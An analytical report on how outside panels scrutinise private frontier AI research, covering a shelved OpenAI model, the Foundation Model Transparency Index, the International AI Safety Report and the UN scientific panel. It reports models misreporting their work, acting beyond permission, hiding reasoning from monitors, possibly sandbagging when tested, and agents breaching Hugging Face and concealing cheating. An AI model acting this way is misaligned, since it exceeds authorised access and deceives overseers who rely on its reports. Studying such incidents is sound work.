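# Opening private AI research to outside scrutiny: what multilateral panels can and cannot do

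## What AI companies keep private, and what outside scrutiny would require

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A handful of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, build most of these models and largely decide for themselves what to publish about the work. The private AI research behind each release consists of models, experiments, training methods, test results and incidents, some of which companies never disclose. Governments and international organisations have tried to examine this research, often by convening panels of experts from several countries. How much a panel can learn depends on how much access companies give it, and they have reasons, some of them good, to limit that access.

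A recent example is GPT-6.1 Astra, a model OpenAI had planned to release in October 2026. On 28 September, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dropped the release because of what its researchers found in internal tests. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* said that OpenAI had not immediately responded to a request for comment. The company confirmed the decision the same day, according to Ray (2026) in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*.

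Most of what the public knows about those tests comes from one employee, Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, whose interview with the Journal also appears in Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*. Jain said that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, in that it did not always tell users truthfully what it had and had not done. She said it also did worse at what OpenAI calls "scope authorization", pushing ahead with tasks without asking permission and at times turning to outside tools where that might be unsafe. According to Jain, the model had become less "lazy", meaning less ready to give up when a task got difficult, but OpenAI has to find the point at which persistence turns into overstepping.

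That is useful but limited. Neither the Journal nor Reuters gives a score, the number of trials, a description of the tasks or the threshold that the model missed, and Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* notes that the Journal did not identify the evaluations. The two accounts also leave unclear whether OpenAI's staff kept using the model. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that Jain said OpenAI sets a particularly high bar for models that go to users. This suggests that a different bar applies to internal deployment, a company's use of a model in its own work.

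On 17 November OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) gives the same company explanation for scrapping the September release as before, with no new figures. OpenAI did publish a system card, a developer's report on its own tests that usually accompanies a release. According to OpenAI's summary, quoted by the commentator thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the new model performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most tests of alignment (how well a model's conduct matches what people want of it), but more often left known obstacles out of its reports on its work. That comparison omits GPT-6.1 Astra, so readers cannot tell from it whether OpenAI fixed the fault that stopped the September release or accepted a milder form of it.

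### What companies withhold

OpenAI publishes far more about the models it does release. Its *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September, includes unflattering findings. The model was better than its predecessor at controlling its chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes out before answering) and less likely to put incriminating information there. When testers asked it to carry out certain acts of sabotage, it sometimes got past OpenAI's monitors.

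Judging by its contents list, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives outsiders a lot to read about how the model behaves in tests, but only about a page on how OpenAI made it and less than a page on how OpenAI uses it internally. The chapter on alignment runs from page 20 to page 43 and includes sections on outside tests by Apollo Research, an evaluation organisation, and by the UK's AI Security Institute, one of the government bodies, usually called AI safety institutes, that test advanced models. The chapter on data and training starts on page 6, and the chapter on internal deployment and the one after it both start on page 7.

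Training data stays obscure even where the law requires a company to describe it, as the EU's AI Act does. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) gives the amount of text only as the highest of the form's three size bands, more than 10 trillion tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). That band has no upper limit, so the true figure could be ten times higher. The only large public dataset OpenAI names is Common Crawl, an archive of web pages. In the field for the most relevant domain names, it lists kinds of site, such as "region-specific portals". It confirms that it obtained private datasets from third parties but names none of them. A publisher cannot tell from the completed form whether a particular archive went into the model.

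OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 gave no details of the model's size, the hardware, the amount of computation, the construction of the dataset or the training method. The report was unusual in that OpenAI said outright that it was leaving these details out. Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues (2023), in *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, took the omissions as a sign that AI developers were on course to repeat the secrecy of social media companies, and judged that transparency was already declining.

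Incidents and failed tests are even harder to scrutinize, because outsiders do not know how many there are. In the summer of 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's internal agents (models that carry out tasks on their own, using software tools) ended up hacking into another AI company, Hugging Face, while working on a cybersecurity test. The Australian government and the United Nations later discovered that OpenAI's agents had used similar, less extensive techniques to get into their websites. Many of the known incidents involved internal models that OpenAI never meant to release, according to the Journal's article in Mint. All of these cases had a victim outside the company who could notice and complain, which would not be true of a mishap that stayed within a company's own systems. OpenAI may not have the full count either. Rai reported that the company was still reviewing what its newer models did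 during testing and said that it could find more incidents.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

Bommasani and colleagues, a team based largely at Stanford University, built an index to measure how much AI companies disclose. It has 100 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company discloses the size of its model, and a company's score is the number it satisfies. In the original version, 32 indicators cover what goes into a model (data, labour, computing power), 33 cover the model itself, including its risks and how the company tests for them, and 35 cover its distribution and use. For the 2023 edition, the team searched public sources under a fixed protocol and then let the companies contest their scores. All ten replied, and eight disputed at least part of their scoring.

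Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, produced the third edition and reviewed the earlier two.

| Edition | Companies scored | Where the information came from | Average | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 10 | Public sources | 37 | 54 (Meta) |
| 2024 | 14 | Reports that the companies wrote for the index | 58 | 85 |
| 2025 | 13 | Company reports for seven, the team's own searches for six | 41 | 95 (IBM) |

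At the bottom, Amazon scored 12 in 2023, and xAI and Midjourney scored 14 in 2025.

Much of the apparent rise and collapse in the averages comes from changes in the exercise. In 2024 the team began asking companies to write reports, and companies used them to publish previously undisclosed information on an average of 16.6 indicators each. This was a real gain in openness, but it also means that the 2023 figure measures what researchers could find, while the 2024 figure measures what companies would disclose when asked. For 2025 the team rewrote the indicators, merging some and splitting others. Twelve now cover how a company acquires its data, including the top five sources for each method, and there are new indicators on model use and monitoring. As a result, a company could lose points without changing anything. Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI were also included for the first time.

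These objections do not explain all of the decline. In 2024 AI21 Labs, one of the more open companies, disclosed the computation, energy and carbon emissions involved in training its model. In 2025 it disclosed none of the three, which a change of indicators cannot explain. A harder test also affects rankings less than raw scores, and among the six companies in all three editions, Meta fell from first to last and OpenAI from second to fifth.

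The index records whether a company has disclosed something, but the team does not check the disclosure against the company's own files. For outside scrutiny, this limit matters more than the index's changing yardstick. The index also scores each company on its flagship model, so it largely misses models that were never released to the public, such as GPT-6.1 Astra. Even for flagship models, Wan and colleagues found that companies often published test results in too little detail for others to reproduce them. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests, so readers cannot tell whether a model scored well because it was capable or because it had already seen the questions.

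### Reasons for secrecy

Bommasani and colleagues write that companies often describe what they withhold as proprietary, or argue that sharing it would weaken their market position and endanger society. Concerns about theft, legal liability, competition law and national security can also count against disclosure. All of these reasons carry some weight against publication, but some of them carry much less against sharing information with a panel that works in confidence.

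A training method loses much of its value once rivals can read it, so companies have a good reason not to publish one. But auditors and tax inspectors routinely read commercial secrets, and panel members who sign confidentiality agreements and have no stake in a competitor could do the same. Finding such members is difficult because few people understand this work, and those who do change jobs. Kevin Klyman, who worked on all three editions of the index, took a role at Google in October 2025. The team had finalised the scores by then and he had no further part in the index, but a company deciding whether to show an outside expert its methods will think about the expert's next employer. A waiting period before members may join a rival would address most of that worry, though it would also put off some of the best candidates. Trade secrecy also covers less than companies might like. It is hard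 to see what a competitor would gain from learning how often GPT-6.1 Astra misreported its own work.

Preventing the spread of dangerous knowledge is a better reason for secrecy, but it applies to a narrower range of material. OpenAI rates GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the "Critical" level of cyber capability, which means that with the right tools and access it can find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. It would be reckless to publish a list of such flaws before anyone had repaired them, but it was not reckless to publish the rating, as OpenAI did. Most findings about danger can be separated in the same way into a result that can be made public and a method that should not be. A panel may need the method to judge the result, in which case it would be safer for a few members with the right training to examine it on everyone's behalf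 than to circulate it to a large and varied membership.

The main theft risk is that someone copies a model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that make up the model itself. OpenAI says that it encrypts saved versions of Astra and has tightened the isolation of its systems, so it would make little sense for the company to send a copy to a panel. But panel members can test a model on the company's own machines and take away only their results. Imitators can also train a cheaper model on another model's answers, a practice known as distillation, but a panel would send very few queries compared with ordinary customers.

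Fear of legal liability is a less flattering reason for companies to keep information private. In the 2023 index, no company scored a point on the copyright and licence status of its training data, which was the subject of lawsuits at the time. Anthropic later settled one such case, *Bartz v. Anthropic*, for $1.5 billion. Sums that large give a company an obvious motive to say nothing. Liability is a poor reason to withhold information from the public, since the public includes the people with a claim. It is a better reason than it seems for withholding information from a panel. If a court can order the panel to hand over its papers, whatever the company shows the panel may reach the company's opponents, so its lawyers will advise against telling either the panel or the public. Legal protection for the panel's papers would solve this problem, though it might also keep evidence of harm from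 the people who suffered it.

Competition law forbids rivals to coordinate, and exchanging prices or release plans can count as coordination. The law gives a company little reason to withhold information from an independent panel, because the panel is not a competitor. It becomes a real constraint when companies' employees sit on the panel, or when the panel passes one company's figures to another. Meeting companies separately and pooling their figures avoids much of this risk.

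The security interests of states are probably the hardest of the six reasons for a panel with worldwide membership to overcome. Confidentiality helps with the other five, but it may not help here, because the objection is to the examiners' nationality. A government that sees a model with advanced cyber capabilities as a military asset will not want experts from a rival state to examine it, however discreet they are, though it might accept scrutiny by its own officials or those of an ally. A confidentiality agreement between the panel and the company would not remove the objection, because it comes from the government.

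### What a panel can ask for

Outside scrutiny means examination by people whom the company neither employs nor controls and who are free to report what they find. Jain's account of GPT-6.1 Astra does not qualify, however candid it was. A multilateral panel is a group of experts set up by several states or an international organisation. Many are agenda-setting panels, which influence what governments and researchers take up through reports or lists of priorities but cannot give orders.

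An evaluation tests a model directly, while an assessment weighs evidence that others have produced. A panel can publish a long and careful assessment of AI risks even if none of its members has tested a model, but its conclusions about private research are then limited by what companies chose to release.

Five questions settle how much access a body has:

1. Who may ask?
2. What may they see?
3. Must the company answer?
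4. Who else learns the answer?
5. Who checks it?

Journalists asked OpenAI about GPT-6.1 Astra and got an interview, which the company could have declined. Their articles made the answer public but don't mention any documents from OpenAI, and the Journal's article doesn't mention anyone outside the company who checked the answer. A body that gets more access than the journalists did may well have to publish less, since a company will usually show more to people who have promised to disclose less.

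An outside body's access can range from published papers to a company's internal files. Reading published papers, system cards and press reports requires no permission. But a panel that relies on them misses whatever they leave out, and so faces the unequal access to information that the UN's scientific panel on AI has described.

Answers to set questions reveal more, because a panel that asks every company the same questions can compare the answers and see which companies left some out. The Transparency Index obtained much new information in 2024 just by asking companies for it. But companies still write their own answers, which can contain very little, as OpenAI's summary of its training data shows. It helps if the panel asks precise questions and has the right to send inadequate answers back.

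Outside tests of a model produce evidence that doesn't come from the company. According to thezvi's reading of the system card, OpenAI's own biological-risk tests of GPT-6.2 Astra suggested little progress since GPT-6 Astra. Two outside evaluators got different results: Sequitur Research found large improvements, and SecureBio found a mixture of gains and losses. To its credit, OpenAI published the disagreement. Evaluators who test the public version, with its refusals in place, learn mostly about the safeguards. To learn what the model could do for someone who got around those safeguards, they need a version without them, and they need it before release if their findings are to affect the release decision.

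A growing weakness of testing is that models may recognise when they are being evaluated and behave differently. OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of this recognition than GPT-6 Astra. thezvi suspects that the model deliberately underperformed on the biological tests for this reason. That is a guess, but outside testers would struggle to rule it out from a few weeks of questions and answers. Even thorough tests of a model will not reveal what data the company used, which incidents it has had or what its staff do with the model.

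To check a company's claims, a panel needs internal records and people who can explain them. For example, OpenAI claims that its new monitoring system took less than 15 minutes to flag an agent that had got through a gap in the company's internet restrictions. This may well be true, but a panel could check it only by reading the logs. OpenAI also reported that in a simulation of more than 54,000 tasks from its own use of Codex, its coding tool, GPT-6 Astra drew roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as the previous model. A panel would need the tasks and the flagging rules to repeat that count.

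Access to staff matters because outsiders cannot request records they don't know exist, and because some factors in a release decision are never written down. Staff are less helpful if the company chooses which of them the panel may meet. With access to both records and staff, a panel investigating GPT-6.1 Astra could read the scores that Jain left out. It could also find out whether employees still use the model and whether OpenAI set the pass mark before seeing the results.

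## The International AI Safety Report: an assessment built on published evidence

The International AI Safety Report regularly surveys what advanced AI can do, what risks it carries and how well anyone can manage them. About thirty governments back it, and independent experts write it from published evidence. They do not test models and have no right to see a company's files, so the report is a good guide to how much a multilateral panel can learn without special access.

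The UK government commissioned the report at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, with the support of 28 countries and the European Union. It chose Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, as chair. An interim version appeared in May 2024 and the first full report in January 2025, according to the UK government's web notice *International AI Safety Report* (2024, since updated). The second full report came out on 3 February 2026, shortly before a summit in India.

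In October 2025, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl explained in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that no single annual report could keep up with the field, so they were publishing a "Key Update" between editions. A second update, on technical safeguards and risk management, followed in November. No further update seems to have appeared since the February 2026 edition.

### Who writes it and who decides

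More than 30 people wrote the 2026 edition under Bengio and two lead writers, Stephen Clare and Carina Prunkl. Most work at universities, think tanks and non-profit research groups, and none lists a major AI developer as an employer. The UK's AI Security Institute and Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec, provide the secretariat.

Governments take part by each nominating one person to an Expert Advisory Panel. Nominees need not be officials. On the UK government's list from July 2025, Canada's is its chief science adviser and Brazil's is a professor at the University of São Paulo. Under the rules in the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), the panel meets at least twice while each report is being prepared and comments on drafts. Bengio has the final say on the scope, writers and wording. If panel members still disagree with him at the end, a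 footnote or appendix can note their views. Ireland's representative used this option in the interim report, objecting that its general tone was "excessively negative".

The UK government said that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) had helped to inspire these principles, but the two bodies work differently. A full IPCC cycle takes five to seven years, and representatives of 195 states approve its summaries for policymakers line by line. Bengio's panel cannot block any sentence of the report, which makes the report much faster to produce and harder for any one government to weaken, but governments have also committed themselves to less.

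The panel for the 2026 edition had nominees from 29 countries, including China, and from the EU, the OECD (an organisation of mostly wealthy countries) and the United Nations. The United States is not on the list, although it produced nearly two-thirds of the notable AI models of 2024, according to a count cited in *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Its absence probably weakens the report's influence more than its evidence, since panel members have no power to obtain company data anyway.

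Companies take part as reviewers. The 2026 edition lists 18 industry reviewers, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, but not xAI, DeepSeek or Alibaba. Reviewers comment on a consolidated draft, and the writers adopt the comments they think appropriate. A company's staff can correct a mistake or point the writers to a document they missed. But they have no duty to back up a comment with data, or to mention that an unreleased model has already made a passage obsolete.

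### The rule on sources

The 2024 rules allow sources that have not been peer reviewed, because the field moves so fast. They require "high-quality" sources but do not define the term, so the writers, and ultimately Bengio, decide what qualifies. In practice, the writers cite preprints and company documents, including system cards, alongside journal articles. Companies decide which of their findings the report can use, because the writers can cite only what has been published, however briefly.

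To help readers judge these sources, Bengio and colleagues put an asterisk beside any reference that was published by a for-profit AI company or has more than half its authors employed by one. More reports should do this, even if the marking is incomplete. The 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind most current models, has no asterisk, although most of its authors worked at Google.

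The asterisks show how much the report depends on developers for evidence on some of its most important subjects. One chart compares leading models with human experts on tests related to biological and chemical weapons, and all four of its sources come from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Bengio and colleagues also write that developers increasingly report attackers using their models, including some with links to states, and all five references for this claim have asterisks. This dependence is hard to avoid because mostly only the company running a model can see what customers ask it to do.

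Pouget, Dennis and colleagues (2024) praised the interim report in *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks*, but criticized it for relying solely on published sources and having no mechanism for taking in proprietary or classified data. Their paper drew on a workshop that the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and an Oxford University institute held that July. The 2026 edition did not change this reliance on published sources. Bengio and colleagues describe it as a synthesis of existing research, using evidence published before December 2025, and their account of the process includes no channel for confidential material.

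The International AI Safety Report acknowledges that it lacks much of what developers know about training data, safety problems and internal tests. It adds that leading companies have internal systems more capable than anything the public can use. Outsiders cannot easily rebuild a model to find out for themselves, because developing a leading one costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and on current trends the largest training runs will cost more than $1 billion by 2027.

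### One claim followed to its source

The evidence on biological weapons is an example of this dependence. Bengio and colleagues write that in a recent "uplift study", AI systems without the relevant safeguards provided substantial help with tasks that stand in for acquiring a biological weapon. An uplift study compares how well people do a task with and without a model, and here the comparison group had only the internet. The reference, marked with an asterisk, is to Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, so the evidence for the claim is a developer's report of a trial of its own models.

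The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) reports that the trial gave groups of eight to ten people up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a bioweapon. The control group had basic internet resources, while the others could also use Claude with its safeguards switched off. The participants came through two contractors, SepalAI and Mercor. Deloitte, a consultancy that is also an industry reviewer of the 2026 edition, graded the plans against a detailed rubric.

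*Claude 4*, an online primer that summarises the system card, reports that the control group scored 25% and the group with Opus 4 scored 63%, each plus or minus 13 percentage points. Anthropic calculated that Opus 4 improved performance by a factor of 2.53 and the smaller Sonnet 4 by 1.70. The company had set 2.8 as the limit of acceptable risk, and considered 2.53 too close to that limit to rule out the need for its stricter safeguards, known as ASL-3. It released Opus 4 under those safeguards as a "precautionary and provisional action" (quoted in Ho and Berg, 2025, *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*).

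If those margins mark the plausible range of each score, the true factor could be anywhere from about 1.3 to 6.3, so the trial cannot show whether the model was above or below 2.8. Caution was a sensible response to that result, but the result is weak evidence for a general statement about AI systems.

Bengio and colleagues' sentence is accurate, but a reader who does not look up the study it cites will probably imagine something larger. They call the study "real-world", but the participants wrote plans and did not have to carry them out. They also discount earlier studies, which found little or no effect, partly because the samples were small and possibly unrepresentative. The study they cite had eight to ten people in a group, so it is open to the same objection, though they say later in the section that larger studies are needed to confirm the results.

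Deloitte's grading gave the finding some outside scrutiny, because it took the scoring away from people with a direct stake in the model. But to repeat the trial, an outside team would need a version of Claude without safeguards, which only Anthropic can provide. Anthropic's system card gives the trial about two pages, according to its contents list. Results from other companies would be the next best check, but the Future of Life Institute listed no such trial for DeepSeek, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI, xAI or Zhipu AI.

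Outsiders can do more when a study needs only a public model. The same section of the 2026 edition cites a study in which OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of experts at troubleshooting virology laboratory protocols, and that reference has no asterisk. Such a test shows that a model knows a lot, but not how much a novice could accomplish with its help, which is what Anthropic was trying to measure.

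### Late evidence and selected evidence

Pouget and colleagues saw that the report could not easily be both rigorous and current. Rigour is a reason to prefer peer-reviewed research, but much of the best work on advanced AI never goes through peer review, and the newest data belongs to companies. If the writers wait for journals, they will be describing models that people have stopped using. Relying on companies gives them newer results, but conflicts of interest, legal worries and competition may affect which results the companies share.

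Even with a loose rule on sources, the report goes out of date quickly. By the time OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the newest evidence in the February edition was nine months old. When Bengio and colleagues judged that current systems lacked the capabilities to escape human control and leave people no clear way of regaining it, they were assessing the models of 2025. They could not take account of the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in the summer of 2026, whatever it implies.

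Key Updates shorten the report's delay but don't give it more access to what companies keep private. For example, the press release in AAP's *Second Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released* says that the number of AI companies with risk management frameworks more than doubled in 2025, but that it remains uncertain how well the frameworks work. Anyone can count the frameworks because companies publish them, but much of the evidence on whether staff follow them, and whether they prevent anything, is inside the companies.

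A company's choice of which results to publish does not always make its model look safe. Anthropic published an alarming result about its own product and deserves some credit for that. But readers cannot tell how many other tests a company ran, or what it would have published if the result had been different. Peer review would not solve this, since reviewers normally judge the paper they are given and cannot search a company's files for the studies it left out.

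Lateness seems the easier of the two faults for readers to allow for. They can see a report's date and consider what has happened since, but they cannot allow for results they do not know exist.

### The evidence dilemma

Bengio and colleagues present the report as a way to help governments with the "evidence dilemma". AI systems improve quickly, while evidence about their risks emerges slowly and is hard to assess. Governments that act early may entrench measures that are ineffective or even harmful, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to danger. The UN's scientific panel on AI, which Bengio also co-chairs, identified much the same problem in its preliminary report, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026).

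Companies are partly responsible for the dilemma. Some of the missing evidence does not exist yet. Nobody knows what many years of talking to an AI companion does to a person, and developers cannot always predict how a new model will behave. Governments have to fund research on such questions and wait for the results. But companies already have other evidence, such as test results and records of safety problems during training. Bengio and colleagues list unequal access to information as a cause of the dilemma, alongside gaps in scientific understanding, and governments could do something about unequal access fairly soon.

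Acting early is also less risky when the action is a request for information. A premature ban might do lasting damage to a useful technology, while a reporting rule introduced too soon would mostly waste some staff time. The rule could still fail if companies answer vaguely, as OpenAI did on the EU's training-data form.

The International AI Safety Report cannot recommend any of this to governments. The 2024 rules forbid policy recommendations, and the 2026 edition follows them. Bengio and colleagues report that China, the EU and the United States have called for more evidence and begun to introduce measures such as safety evaluations, incident reporting and whistleblower protection, but that these measures are too new for anyone to know how useful they will be.

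### The proposal for two reports

Pouget and colleagues concluded that no single body could be fast, rigorous, independent and acceptable to every government, and proposed dividing the work between two reports. The UN would produce a broad report every few years, covering benefits as well as risks, with governments closely involved in the drafting, as in the IPCC. Independent scientists would write a narrower one at least once a year, covering only the risks of advanced AI. This second report would succeed the one the UK had started and have a permanent host, perhaps the OECD, the International Science Council or the network of AI safety institutes. The two teams would share some experts and events, but neither would have to wait for the other or agree with it.

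Much of this has happened, at least in outline. The UN panel published its preliminary report in July 2026 and plans a fuller one for 2027. Bengio and colleagues narrowed their 2026 edition to risks at the frontier of AI capabilities, dropping subjects such as bias, privacy and copyright, partly to complement the UN's work. Bengio leads one report and co-chairs the other, which makes coordination easy. But it also gives one scientist a large part in both, which fits poorly with the aim of drawing on separate strengths.

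Other parts of the plan have gone less well. The UN did not obviously follow the advice to let governments help with the drafting. Its panel members serve independently of any government, institution or company, according to The Standard's *UN report sees enormous potential benefits and big risks from AI*. That is closer to the scientist-led model that Pouget and colleagues had advised against. The narrower report also has no permanent home. In January 2025 the UK government (2025) agreed to keep providing the secretariat until the report found a suitable host, and the 2026 edition still came out under British Crown copyright. This arrangement has kept the report going, but it depends on one government's goodwill.

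Pouget and colleagues' most important suggestion for access to private research was that trusted intermediaries should collect test results, usage figures and observed effects from companies, then filter, combine and anonymise them before passing them to scientists. Reporting requirements could encourage companies to take part, as could safe harbours, which protect a company from certain legal consequences of what it discloses. One workshop participant said that companies were interested. The intermediary would still need to check what it received, because companies could be as selective with confidential data as with published data.

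The International AI Safety Report has no such arrangement. Pouget and colleagues thought AI safety institutes were well placed to act as intermediaries. The UK's institute both tests companies' models and helps run the report's secretariat, but the published procedures include no way for it to pass on to the writers what it learns in confidence.

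## The UN scientific panel on AI: a global mandate and its limits

The International AI Safety Report depends on the goodwill of one government. The United Nations has since set up the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which has a mandate from more governments than any other panel on AI. The General Assembly created it in August 2025 and appointed its 40 members in February 2026. They report every year on AI's opportunities, risks and effects, but they have no more right than the public to see what goes on inside an AI company.

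### What the General Assembly asked for

Resolution 79/325, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), sets out the panel's tasks. The panel must produce "evidence-based scientific assessments synthesizing and analysing existing research" in one summary report a year, plus thematic briefs when members think them necessary. The reports should be relevant to policy without prescribing any. Members elect two co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country. They chose Bengio and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate. The panel presents its annual report at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a UN conference, and the co-chairs update the Assembly up to twice a year.

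The UN General Assembly adopted the resolution without a vote, perhaps because it demands so little of anyone outside the UN. It does not give the panel a right to request information from companies, oblige companies to reply, or require governments to share what their own AI institutes have learned. The closest provision lets the panel "consult informally with external experts". Those experts could include OpenAI's engineers, but their participation would be voluntary.

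The Assembly could not have done much more by itself, since its resolutions do not bind private companies. But it could have called on companies to cooperate with the panel, or urged governments to require cooperation. It asked the private sector only for voluntary contributions to support the panel and the conference.

"Existing research" can include unpublished work, so if Anthropic offered the panel an unpublished test result, members could use it without breaching their mandate. However, the Assembly set out no procedure for receiving such material in confidence, and a panel that writes for every government would struggle to rely on a result it could not show them.

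The panel must also stay out of military AI, an exclusion that negotiators widened over successive drafts. In the second revision, the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning* (2025), the words "non-military domain" described only the Global Digital Compact, the 2024 agreement in which governments promised to create the panel. The next draft applied the limit to the resolution itself. By 17 July 2025, the fourth revision had extended it to "the activities of the Panel", and the Assembly kept that wording.

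The military exclusion matters for access because programmers and armies can use the same model. The panel has interpreted the exclusion as also covering malicious uses of chemical and biological technology when they concern the military domain. Models with advanced cyber capabilities would be harder to classify. A government could use the exclusion to keep them from the panel, and the resolution does not settle who would decide whether it applies.

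### Forty members and an American objection

António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, picked the 40 names from more than 2,600 candidates, according to the Philippine news outlet Inquirer. Three UN bodies reviewed the applications first: the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), UNESCO and the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies. Under the resolution, no more than two members may share a nationality or an employer, and UN staff cannot serve. The Secretary-General also had to balance regions and genders and give "due consideration" to governments' nominees. The panel's members come from 37 countries, with two each from China, Germany and the United States.

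The Assembly approved the list of members over objections from the United States. The American delegate told the Assembly that her country would not "cede authority over AI to international bodies" that authoritarian regimes might influence, and she complained of the "nontransparent way" the UN had chosen the members.

The first complaint is weak. The panel has no authority over AI, so the United States cedes none to it, and the members from China, Russia and Iran make up a tenth of the total. The complaint about transparency is stronger. Candidates had to disclose all financial, professional and personal interests that might affect their impartiality, and members must keep those disclosures up to date. But the Assembly did not require anyone to publish them, and it did not say what should happen when a member has a conflict of interest.

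American opposition probably weakens the UN panel more than it weakens the International AI Safety Report, because the panel's main advantage is its claim to speak to everyone. That opposition also gives American developers an easy excuse to decline an invitation.

### What the preliminary report says about companies

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI first met in March 2026 and published its first assessment on 1 July. In those months it held more than 60 virtual meetings and a three-day meeting in Madrid. Its *Preliminary Report* covers topics ranging from crop forecasts to chatbots that flatter suicidal teenagers, and is unusually blunt about the position of outsiders trying to assess frontier models.

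The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) writes that only developers can see into their systems. Companies largely design the methods used to evaluate them. The law requires some disclosures, but government experts mainly receive the test data that developers choose to share. Without the kind of rigorous independent assessment that medicines and aircraft undergo, assurance of safety "largely depends on developer goodwill".

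This description is fair but not new. The panel's only reference for the passage is the 2026 International AI Safety Report, which Bengio chaired. A minister who reads both reports may take their agreement as confirmation, although the panel borrowed the point from the earlier report. The point would be more convincing if the panel had described its own attempts to get information from developers, including any refusals.

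Drug companies run most of their own trials, much as AI companies run most of their own tests. Regulators protect patients through their power to demand the trial results and refuse to approve the drug. An outside tester of AI models without either power would help only a little, since the company could still decide what to hand over and when to release the model.

Elsewhere in the report, the panel identifies several things that outsiders need and lack:

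- Some researchers train a second program to read a model's internal activity and judge, for instance, whether the model is being honest. Outsiders can check such a tool on a closed model only if the developer gives them deeper access than customers get.
- Developers can publish anonymised totals showing how people use their models, but they have no common standard for doing so.
- National statistical offices need more access to developers' data if they are to measure what AI does to jobs, wages and productivity.

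These would be sensible and fairly modest requests, but the panel does not address them to anyone. Its closing list of evidence gaps, offered only as examples, covers productivity, employment, biological weapons, the environment and several other subjects, but not the test results and incident records that companies keep private. The panel says it will next produce more thematic briefs, consider the outcomes of the Global Dialogue, hold consultations and have closer contact with scientists, but it does not say it will ask companies for anything.

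### Evidence from the companies under assessment

A week after the report came out, five researchers at Umeå University in Sweden published a critique, *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026). They argued that the panel warns against developers' self-assessment but relies on "developer-produced and developer-adjacent evidence" for its own claims about what AI can do. They objected that the panel never explained how it corrects for the source of this evidence, though they did not ask it to discard the evidence.

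They could have chosen better examples. They mention benchmark scores and the estimate that the length of task AI agents can complete doubles every few months. That estimate comes from METR, a non-profit that sets the tasks and runs the models itself. METR depends on developers for access to models, but this is very different from developers evaluating their own models. Much of the benchmark data comes from Epoch AI, a research organisation that compiles scores from many sources.

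Other claims in the report are harder for outsiders to check. The panel states that over a billion people use conversational AI every week. Its footnote cites OpenAI's own figure of nearly a billion weekly users for ChatGPT and notes that other companies report hundreds of millions, but that no provider publishes a comparable total across platforms. Someone who uses two chatbots may be counted in both companies' figures. The panel also repeats a report that AI writes 75% of developers' new code, a figure no outsider can verify. It says that developers set their own risk thresholds without outside verification, and both of its references for this are Anthropic publications.

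Some of the evidence is old. The panel writes that deception by AI models is "increasingly observed in practice", but the passage cites only a survey published in 2024, which cannot show any increase since then. Members also concede that their figures on AI's ability to do AI research are a lower bound, because models have since improved.

The Umeå researchers are right on the main point. The UN panel had three months and no access to unpublished company research, so it had to use what companies had published, as the International AI Safety Report does. But that report, led by the panel's co-chair Yoshua Bengio, marks company-authored references with an asterisk. The UN panel did not adopt this practice, which would take an afternoon. It does not seem to have replied publicly to the critique.

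### The brief on the Hugging Face attack

The panel published its first thematic brief on 21 September, as world leaders gathered in New York for the General Assembly. The brief deals with the breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents that summer. This was very fast for a UN body, and covering the breach in the annual report would have meant waiting until 2027.

dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance* summarises the facts in the brief. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. They got round the restrictions on the test, coordinated through an internal software tool that nobody had designed for that purpose, and obtained internet and administrator access without authorisation. Some concealed their attempts to cheat. The brief cites a report on the incident that METR had published in August, which gives the same totals for agents and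 messages. The panel could describe the inside of OpenAI's test because others had already been inside and published what they found.

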